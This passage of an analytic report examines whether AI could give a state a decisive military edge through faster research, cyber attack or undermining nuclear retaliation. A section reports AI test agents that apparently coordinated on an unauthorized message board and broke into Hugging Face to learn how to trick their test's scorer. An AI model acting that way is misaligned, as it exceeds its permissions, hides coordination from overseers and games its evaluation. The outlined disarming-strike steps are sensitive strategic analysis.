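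These predictions are based on reasoning about speed, and no war has tested them. But Lacey's emphasis on the opening of a war exposes a gap in Weisiger's argument. Both sides in Ukraine have had years to develop counters to each other's inventions. If AI decided a war in its first week, a counter that took two months to develop would come too late.

### How a lead of a few months could widen

Rivals of the leading country will probably have capable AI too, so the reply also depends on the leader widening its lead over them. For example, suppose one country is three months ahead of another when its AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster. In the three months before the rival reaches the same threshold and speeds up too, the leader makes 30 months of progress at the old rate.

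The rival is still only three calendar months behind, but the gap in capability has grown from three months of ordinary progress to two and a half years. The gap grows further if research keeps accelerating, but if the leader hits a limit, such as a shortage of computing power, the rival catches up three months later. So the leader may have only a short time to turn its better AI into a military advantage or to stop the rival.

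RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines the problem more fully by modeling two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology quality, intensity of deployment and hardware capacity, so a country needs more than the best AI to stay ahead. Under some conditions the gaps reinforce each other until the follower can hardly compete, and under others an early lead fades. The author warns that governments could overreact to a lead that will not last or underestimate one that will.

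Copying can also close a gap. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, contrasted AI with the hydrogen bomb, which a rival might match in about three years. Based on the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, he thought a rival might match an AI model in about three months by distilling it, which means training its own model on the original's outputs. But distillation requires access to the leader's model. If a government kept its best system secret, the system would be harder to copy, although someone could still steal it.

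Foreign policy experts disagree sharply about whether leads in AI will last. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reported a survey of more than 350 people. Forty-six percent expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected that dozens of states and other groups would. Few chose a position near the middle. The question was about whatever AI is most advanced in 2035, so it covered futures with and without superintelligence.

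Among the gradualists, Mazarr takes very powerful AI most seriously. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps," at different times in different fields, so that no country gains an advantage in everything at once. Some activities, including strategic decision making, are so complex and subject to chance that greater intelligence may not bring proportionally better results. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products.

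Uneven progress could still leave the weaker side vulnerable. If AI became superhuman at a few decisive military tasks long before it mastered the rest, the leader would not need an advantage in everything. Mazarr accepts that his conclusion could change if a single profound threshold did appear.

### Which of Weisiger's steps hold either way

Some of Weisiger's steps describe limits that would apply to any attacker, however intelligent. Others hold only if AI remains a tool of existing armed forces or the other side has time to respond.

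| Weisiger's step | Does it still hold if AI is a strategic actor? |
|---|---|
| Opponents can act unpredictably | Yes, but this may protect them little against much better weapons or surveillance |
| Prepared defenses are costly to break | Yes, if the attacker has to take ground; less so if it can win another way |
| Every innovation draws a counter | Only if the rival can invent and field the counter in time |
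| Armies need constant resupply | Yes, until AI can greatly speed up production |
| Victory does not bring political control | Mostly, if the winner wants to govern; less so if it only wants to disarm its rivals |

Counter-innovation depends most heavily on AI remaining a tool. If an army needs three months to counter a new weapon or tactic and its enemy introduces one a year, the army has an answer most of the time. If the enemy introduces one every two weeks, the army is always preparing for methods the enemy has already replaced. A superintelligence might be able to invent at that pace. But replacing thousands of missiles that quickly would be far harder than changing software and tactics, so resupply might still slow it down.

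The point about political control seems to hold however capable the AI is, because people can resist any occupier. But Weisiger's examples, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, show how hard it is to build a friendly government in a defeated country. A state that wanted only to destroy a rival's weapons and AI laboratories could leave the rival's government in place. To keep its advantage, it would have to prevent the rival from rebuilding, which might require inspections or repeated attacks rather than an occupation. The examples are less relevant to that kind of dominance.

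How much of an obstacle an opponent's nuclear weapons pose depends on whether AI could find and stop them. Weisiger assumes that hiding them will remain easier than finding them.

The strategic-actor view also has a difficulty, because somebody has to put the AI in charge. Rong and Hu ask whether commanders can hand over the authority to fire. Refusing would make AGI a much weaker deterrent, while agreeing would let machines decide who lives and dies. A government's hesitation over this would be another kind of adoption lag, though a single order might end it, whereas ordinary adoption takes thousands of separate decisions. Lacey would reply that countries that hesitate will lose to those that do not.

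An AI might also act without permission, a problem Mitre lists separately from the wonder weapon. The abrupt-shift view therefore depends on an AI that can run a war independently while still obeying its owner. Lacey acknowledges the need for obedience by assuming that superintelligent systems stay aligned, meaning that they keep doing what their developers intend.

### Preparing without assuming that the first mover wins

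Governments have to prepare before they know which of these views is right. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, even as those forces change rapidly. Their plan, which does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down, draws on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

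Beliefs about AGI are one reason to start early. Karl Mueller, one of the two, had already argued in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon might attack to prevent it. Weisiger similarly argues that the military pursuit of AI will be destabilizing only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Resilience could calm such fears, because a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike first, and its rival has less to gain from attacking data centers that are well protected or easy to replace.

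If Weisiger is right about first-mover advantages, the United States would lose little by following this strategy, since resilient infrastructure is also useful against ordinary attacks. If the abrupt-shift view is right, the strategy's value depends on the kind of protection it provides. A device built to jam one type of drone may be useless against weapons that a superintelligence invents later. Spare equipment and systems that keep working without a network would help against a wider range of attacks, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

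## Could AI win by cyber attack alone?

Cyber attack is the most plausible way to gain a military advantage through software alone, because it needs no factories. AI already finds software flaws much faster than people repair them, and more capable AI could do enormous damage to a rival. Disarming a great power is far harder, and there is little evidence that AI could do it through software alone.

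### How a disarming strike would work

The argument for a disarming cyber strike has four steps:

1. AI finds flaws in the software of a rival's armed forces, power grid and communications faster than the rival can repair them.
2. The attacker uses those flaws to get into a very large number of systems and keeps its access secret.
3. On a chosen day it disables those systems together, before the rival can disconnect them or respond.
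4. The rival cannot restore them before the attacker has secured what it wanted.

The need for secrecy and precise timing makes disarming a rival by cyber attack much harder than ordinary hacking. A criminal who fails to get into one company can try another, but a state needs working access to nearly every system its rival could use to retaliate, all on the same day. If the rival discovers one intrusion, it will start looking for the rest.

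The attacker's goal could be only to prevent cyber retaliation, as in Mitre's example, or to shut down all of a rival's forces, as Aschenbrenner expects. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues still listed how much AI would lower the cost of cyber attacks as an open technical question. A good deal of evidence on the first two steps has appeared since.

### What the Mythos models can do

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with unusual hacking ability. The company first gave the model to selected companies and software developers through Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. More than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

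An attacker has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a way to use the flaw to make the software misbehave. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Its successor, Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better.

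Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Participating companies found far more flaws after April, but they also spent far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program that people and AI tools had already checked many times, it found one minor flaw. This is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that repeated searches can leave a stronger attacker with little to find.

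The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. However, the designers had built a route to the goal into each network, and a real military network may not have one. Three successes in ten would be useful for espionage, where an attacker can try again, but a disarming strike has to succeed almost everywhere on the first attempt.

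### More flaws than fixes

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by November 13. By another count, 48,150 were published in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI.

Attackers use only about 1.4 percent of these flaws, according to VulnCheck, and that share has barely changed. Flaws found with AI seem no more useful to attackers than others. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent.

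Attacks still increase if attackers exploit a steady share of a growing number of flaws. At 1.4 percent, they would have used about 670 of the flaws published in 2025 and about 1,400 of those published by mid-November 2026. Other counts show slower growth. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the US government's list of exploited flaws grew 37 percent faster than a year earlier, while published flaws rose 105 percent. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026). The lists use different standards of proof, but none shows exploitation growing faster than discovery.

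These figures only weakly support the gradualists' view, because the lists include only attacks that somebody noticed. A state preparing a single large strike would save the best software flaws it had found for that strike, so they would not appear on any list beforehand.

Fixing software flaws is much slower than finding them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of flaws its models had found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. On November 2 the record held 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added about 215 findings a day and one fix every three or four days.

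These numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the record leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. Some findings are also mistaken or trivial, and curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports from one of Anthropic's scanning services. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, of which 629, about one in eight, were confirmed as patched. Anthropic says it also fixed more than 18,000 problems in its own systems. An organization that controls its software and can install the fixes itself evidently moves much faster than scattered volunteers.

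A patch protects only the machines that receive it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that many owners have not yet patched. Google's researchers likewise attributed the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to attackers developing exploits for newly published flaws faster, rather than to a large number of secret flaws.

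### Why secret flaws do not stay secret

A disarming strike depends on a stockpile of software flaws unknown to the victim, and AI is making such stockpiles harder to keep. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different searchers increasingly find the same flaws, so the company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days to repair a serious flaw before publishing it. VulnCheck saw the same trend in Anthropic's record, where duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months.

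Suppose a state knows of 100 secret flaws in its rival's systems, and each month the rival finds and repairs a fixed share of those that remain. After a year, 54 flaws are left if the rival repairs 5 percent a month, but only 7 if it repairs 20 percent.

The attacker can keep looking for new flaws, and it may keep its access to a system after the original flaw is fixed. But a state whose stockpile of flaws is shrinking has a reason to strike soon. The first-mover advantage that Danzig called significant but perishable is dangerous for this reason.

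Rediscovery would help the rival less if the leader's AI were far more capable. Models of similar ability tend to find the same flaws, but a superintelligence might find some that no other system could recognize. Those flaws would stay secret until the rival's AI caught up.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the findings of OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were working on a cybersecurity test, and records of their reasoning show that their most common purpose in the attack was to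 learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had carried out an intrusion into the company's systems from start to finish. The attack began in earnest on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it offers to the public. The company detected and analyzed the attack largely with its own AI.

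The number of participants matters most for the abrupt-shift view. Few governments could put 700 skilled hackers on one target, and these attackers joined over a few days without anyone recruiting or directing them. This is direct evidence that AI can relieve the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer considers the main obstacle to strategic cyber attack.

The incident offers much less support for the rest of the argument. Hugging Face is a commercial service on the open internet, and it noticed the intrusion within days. The agents were trying to get information, so their success does not show that they could have disabled the company or kept it offline.

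OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until about a week after the breach. That would be a serious problem for a government planning a secret strike, because agents that attacked the wrong target or attacked too early would give the plan away. OpenAI was running these models without the safeguards it applies to its public products, so a deliberate operation might be better controlled. Still, a leader would need to be very confident in the agents before risking a war on them.

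### Stuxnet and isolated networks

Defense analysts often answer claims about cyber weapons by citing Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that had damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that it is arguably the most successful cyber attack ever to cause physical damage, and that it was "really hard to achieve." He warned against believing in "magic cyber weapons" that open any network on demand. Important networks are hardened, and attackers constantly test them, which gives their owners practice defending them.

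Stuxnet took years to prepare, and Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. If two of the world's most capable states needed years to damage part of one plant, disabling a great power's armed forces in a day seems far-fetched.

But much of the time spent preparing Stuxnet went into expert work. People had to learn how the plant's control systems behaved, write a program that would damage the machines without alarming the operators, and test it. AI could do a large part of this work faster, and for a thousand targets at once. Stuxnet's long preparation is therefore weak evidence about what a superhuman attacker could do.

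Other parts of the operation depended less on expert labor. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of one particular plant. They also had to get the program into a network with no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry it in, knowingly or not. Many military and industrial systems are isolated in the same way, and even a superintelligence cannot send commands to a machine that receives no outside signals.

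Isolation is less complete in practice than on paper, because isolated systems still need updates, spare parts and maintenance, any of which can carry malware. Stuxnet proves that an attacker can reach an isolated system. A superhuman AI might also deceive staff or find a forgotten connection. Once inside, it might find old flaws, because owners are often slow to update such systems. Anthropic makes an exception to its new deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

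An attacker would still need a separate way into each isolated network, and many of those ways depend on people and objects that move at ordinary speed. It could prepare them over several years, but then it could not gain its advantage within weeks of a breakthrough in AI. Of all the objections to the disarming strike, physical separation seems to weaken least as the attacker becomes more intelligent.

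### Russia's cyber attacks on Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best evidence of what a major cyber power can achieve in a large war. Russian hackers had practiced there for years. In December 2015 they cut electricity to about 230,000 customers, and workers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. In 2017 a destructive Russian program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and caused billions of dollars in damage.

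In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's ground invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working. That April, Russian hackers tried to cut Ukraine's power and failed. In December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, left some 24 million customers without service, many of them for days. None of these attacks stopped the Ukrainian army from fighting.

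The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued before the invasion that hackers face a trade-off among speed, intensity and control. An operation that moves quickly or does great damage is more likely to fail or to spread out of control. NotPetya fits this pattern. To combine a cyber attack with a ground offensive, a general needs to know what will stop working, when, and for how long, and hackers can seldom promise that.

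The trade-off exists partly because skilled people are scarce. A small team that attacks many targets can't study each one carefully. A million copies of a superhuman AI could, so they might achieve speed, intensity and control together. They could also attack again each time the defenders restored a system. Russia's poor results are therefore weak evidence of what such an attacker could do.

Some of Ukraine's defenses would still work against an AI. In 2015, workers restored the power without using the computers that the hackers had taken over. After the 2022 attack, Ukrainian units switched to other means of communication, including SpaceX satellite terminals. An AI would have to disable the replacement network too, and then whatever came after it. Armies can also fight with paper maps, runners and orders given in advance, though much less effectively. A modern force that has never practiced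 this could do far worse than Ukraine, which had expected Russian cyber attacks for years and had help from foreign governments and companies.

### Defenders with AI of their own

AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face used AI to catch hundreds of attacking agents, and Anthropic notes that models can now help fix flaws as well as find them. Defenders also have some natural advantages, since they can read their own source code, search it before an attacker does, and protect every user with a single fix. Researchers at Cisco's security unit Talos expect the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has searched the world's old code.

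This protects a country only if its AI is good enough, though it may not have to equal the attacker's. According to Epoch AI, the security startup AISLE found that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, but a defender can run a cheap model many times. A determined defender might be able to protect itself if the attacker's system is only months ahead.

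If only the attacker has superintelligence, the objection is much weaker. The attacker could also use its AI to secure its own networks first, which would make cyber retaliation difficult. Respondents to IST's survey tended to expect attackers to gain from AI before defenders do.

Slow adoption of AI favors the attacker in cyber conflict. An attacker needs a capable model and a small organization willing to use it, while a defender has to repair millions of machines that belong to thousands of agencies, contractors and utilities. If the Pentagon takes years to put defensive AI on its networks, a rival has longer to strike. Danzig told ChinaTalk that one reason to expect such a delay is that the US armed forces have services for land, sea, air and space but none for cyber, so budgets and promotions tend to neglect it.

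### Damaging a great power and disarming it

A superhuman cyber attack could plausibly do great damage. Power companies, ports, hospitals and banks run on connected software, much of it old, and most defend it less well than an army would. An attack on all of them at once could kill many people and wipe out a large part of a year's economic output. It could also delay an army's fuel, ammunition and reinforcements, since armed forces depend on civilian railways and telephone networks.

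A country badly damaged by cyber attacks may still be able to fight. Disarming it requires a much higher rate of success than damaging it. Suppose a country has 200 independent military systems that could strike back. An attack that disables each one with 95 percent probability leaves ten working on average, and one that succeeds 99 percent of the time leaves two. Two working air bases would hardly matter, but two working nuclear missile launchers may be enough to deter the attack.

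Many real systems run the same software, so they are not fully independent. An attacker's best hope for a disarming strike is a shared flaw that could disable a whole class of weapons, but a single repair made the day before could protect them all. A leader ordering the attack would face a wide range of possible results and could not rehearse it on the real target.

The attacker also has to make the effects last. Technicians can reload software, replace computers and disconnect machines from the network, so a paralyzed force may recover within days or weeks. The attacker could use that time to bomb the force or seize territory, but it would need missiles, aircraft and troops in position, so it would not be winning by software alone. A week of paralysis could still decide a limited war, for example over an island.

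Exercises that pit AI against trained defenders would be better evidence of how much AI could achieve by cyber attack than counts of flaws and repairs, which cannot settle the question. The AI would attack isolated military networks while the defenders, with AI of their own, tried to find it and restore what it broke. If AI regularly won without being noticed and kept the systems down for weeks, gradualists would have to give up much of their case on cyber attack. If defenders with slightly older models usually recovered within days, those who expect an abrupt shift would have to base their case on new weapons or a very large lead in AI. Neither result would show whether AI could also reach the systems that command nuclear weapons.

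## Could AI make nuclear retaliation impossible?

AI will probably make some nuclear weapons easier to find and attack, but a leader who wanted to disarm a nuclear power would need to be confident of stopping nearly all of its weapons. Without that confidence, no state has a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear rival. Most published studies suggest that a lead in AI would not provide that confidence, as long as the weaker country has time to respond. The studies are less useful for predicting what would happen if superintelligence gave one country several new military technologies within a year or two.

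### What an attacker would have to overcome

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy strikes first. It depends on how many weapons would survive and reach their targets, so nuclear powers hide, move or bury their weapons. The United States has missiles in underground silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. As long as enough of a state's weapons would survive, attacking it would be suicidal, even for a much stronger state.

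In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani described three ways an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike." It could also disable the systems that carry launch orders or shoot down the missiles the rival fires back.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably be enough to make nuclear retaliation impossible. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip behind enemy lines to sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. AI might also discover something new, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely.

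*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most contests, for example with a cyber weapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure, but its rivals' nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would end nuclear deterrence as well. It might come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, from tracking every mobile launcher, or from a missile shield. The paper presents these as possibilities, along with "unknown unknowns."

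### Why destroying most of the weapons is not enough

The political scientist James Fearon answered such claims in the September 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a disarming strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps, and that nearly all of them have to work the first time. He means this argument to cover even the most capable systems, since he deliberately uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence.

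Suppose a country has 12 missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one in time. If success against one submarine does not affect the chance of success against another, the attacker has a 54 percent chance (0.95^12) of destroying all 12.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
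| 12 submarines | 95% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 12 submarines | 99% | 89% | 0.1 |
| 100 trucks | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| All 112 | 99% | 32% | 1.1 |
| All 112 | 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

A single surviving submarine can be enough to deter an attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a joint interview with Lalwani that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

The leader would also have to know how likely a first strike was to succeed. A first strike or a disarming cyber attack happens once, without a full rehearsal, so engineers can't improve it by watching it run every day, as they can with an air traffic system. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that was "100% certain" where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The attacker might also worry that the rival had secretly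 broken into the attacker's systems.

Meanwhile the rival can make the task harder. If it adds 900 dummy trucks that the attacker cannot tell from the real ones, the attacker has to hit 1,000 vehicles. Crews can also choose hiding places at random, which helps as long as no sensor watches the trucks continuously. Fearon draws here on a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any computer.

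### Finding submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly find submarines by sound. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. AI could help detect them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. It could also steer underwater drones that follow a submarine once another sensor has found it.

Two recent studies conclude that this will not expose whole fleets. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improved detection, and it did so modestly. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

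In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects American, Russian and Chinese submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect, but they stay closer to home, where aircraft, attack submarines and mines can protect them. A navy can install and maintain new sensors more easily off its own coast than off a distant enemy's, so the sensors may help a country protect its submarines before they help an enemy find them.

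Stefanick assumes, however, that the two sides will improve their sensors roughly in parallel. Someone who expects an abrupt shift would reject that assumption. There is a partial precedent for one side pulling ahead. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says the US advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

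Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could create a greater opportunity for a strike that prevents nuclear retaliation. Radar satellites might spot a moving submarine's surface wake. In clear weather, satellites using laser pulses might detect a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 meters. Underwater drones would then follow any submarine the satellites found.

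Pimpale argues mostly that AI would make it affordable to build known types of sensor in huge numbers. But if Sanchez is right that space-based sensors do not improve detection, building more of them would not solve the problem. The leader would need AI to discover a better way of sensing, which is possible but much harder to forecast. China also has an ocean surveillance initiative called Transparent Oceans, though Horowitz (2026) cautioned in congressional testimony that public information about it is limited.

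### Trucks and surprise attacks

AI may do better against missile trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bombard.

Some countermeasures are cheap. Crews can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or drive faster. In a crisis, a country could also shoot down some of the satellites watching its trucks, though this might start a war.

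In a longer technical analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that an attacker would do best to launch a surprise strike in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their missile trucks at known bases and only a handful of submarines are at sea. The attacker could also use missiles that arrive in under ten minutes, before a government could assess the warning and order a response.

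This changes the odds considerably. In the earlier example, suppose the 100 trucks are parked at ten bases and only four of the 12 submarines are at sea. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each base and a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine at sea, it has a 74 percent chance of destroying them all. If the trucks are dispersed and all 12 submarines are at sea, the same odds per target give it a 20 percent chance. Both chances would be lower if they included silos, bombers and any submarines in port.

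A one-in-four chance of nuclear retaliation would still deter most leaders. The rival can also remove much of the attacker's advantage by keeping more trucks and submarines on patrol, which costs money but does not require advanced AI.

### Shooting down what survives

With good missile defense, a first strike would not have to destroy every enemy weapon. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale. If one surviving submarine fired 200 warheads, the defender would need 2,000 interceptors of that quality, ten for each warhead, to have a 93 percent chance of stopping them all.

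The industrial explosion that Aschenbrenner expects could supply that many interceptors. But the calculation assumes that they miss independently, and a decoy that fools one may fool all ten. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

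Pimpale thinks AI could reverse these economics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's costs stay the same, the defender spends only a tenth as much. A leader might then put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

According to Pimpale's figures, production accounts for 31 to 51 percent of spending at two rocket companies, and research and administration for the rest. If AI made all the research and administration free, the total cost would fall by a factor of two or three. In the example, the price has to fall tenfold just to match the missile's, so the remaining savings would have to come from cheaper components and manufacturing. Pimpale expects those savings too, partly because military products involve so much paperwork.

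Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered another way. Fearon suggests that a threatened country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide weapons on the seabed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defense. Fearon writes that it "would really be something" if AI could detect every smuggling attempt too.

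These alternatives would endanger everyone. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could go missing, or its discovery could start the war it was meant to deter. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence may bring new risks even if they succeed.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker that could stop the launch order might not have to find every weapon immediately. But the United States controls its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

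To stop AI hackers, Fearon would isolate these systems more strictly and protect radio messages with random codes printed on paper. Some forces can also retaliate without a new order. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

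Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. It might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to hunt down more weapons. But a rival that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack.

If AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, isolating the computers would not help, and Fearon admits he is not sure what would. He considers such powers fanciful. He also objects to debates in which AI can do anything that physics allows, comparing them to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. Governments cannot plan against an unlimited list of threats, but a threat that is too vague to plan against could still turn out to be real.

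### What if one breakthrough defeated everything?

People who expect an abrupt shift can reply that the arithmetic in the table is misleading, because a breakthrough in sensing or command could work against many weapons at once. Suppose AI leads to a way of finding submarines that has a 90 percent chance of working and, if it works, reveals all 12. The attacker then has about a 90 percent chance of destroying the whole fleet. If the attacker instead needed 12 independent attempts with the same odds, all of them would succeed only 28 percent of the time. For 100 trucks, the chance that all the independent attempts would succeed is about 1 in 38,000.

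Pimpale's radar satellites are one such link, since they would look for both submarines and trucks. A flaw shared by many command computers would be another.

But if the weapons share a weakness, the attacker's failures are linked too. In the 10 percent of cases in which the new method fails, all 12 submarines survive instead of one or two. The attacker is less likely to suffer any retaliation, but the retaliation it risks is far worse.

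Fearon's objection about testing is also weaker for sensors than for the rest of the operation. A navy can practice following a rival's submarines for years, as the US Navy did in the Cold War, and check how often it loses them, though it could not practice destroying them all at once.

Most nuclear powers keep different kinds of weapons, partly so that no single discovery can defeat them all. A way to find submarines, for example, wouldn't stop a missile from launching from a silo. A single breakthrough is therefore most dangerous to a country like Britain, which has only submarine-launched missiles. To disarm Russia or China, the country leading in AI would probably need several breakthroughs, and would have to turn them all into working forces before its rival adapted.

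*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay from the AI-risk side, makes a similar concession. It treats a first strike alone as too uncertain, but says that a strike combined with missile defense could plausibly work. It argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, and that the value of that time depends on what the country can do with it. China could use its own AI to protect its forces. Russia, which has almost no AI industry, would slowly fall behind, and smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable.

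Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival. In that time, the rival could build decoys and send out more patrols, but it might not finish a new class of submarine. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a very fast takeoff in AI "could really change the calculus." She and Fearon expect deterrence to last largely because they expect the weaker side to keep responding, so their case would be much weaker if that side could not respond in time.

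A leader might also get much of what it wants without disarming anyone, by demanding a series of concessions that are each too small to justify a nuclear war. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run more risk can outbid a stronger opponent. A weaker country would therefore give way mostly on matters it cares less about. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it well against invasion.

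### Acting on a false belief

Mueller's warning about leaders' false beliefs also applies to nuclear forces. If a government wrongly concludes that its submarines will soon be detectable, it may fear losing its deterrent and attack its rival's data centers while it still can. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that such a government may feel an "imperative to strike first."

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage against any rival that tries to dominate through AI. As a precedent, they recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. They think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace if governments manage it carefully.

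In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would take action serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but the first is about what China would believe, and China could believe it even if dozens of its warheads would survive an attack.

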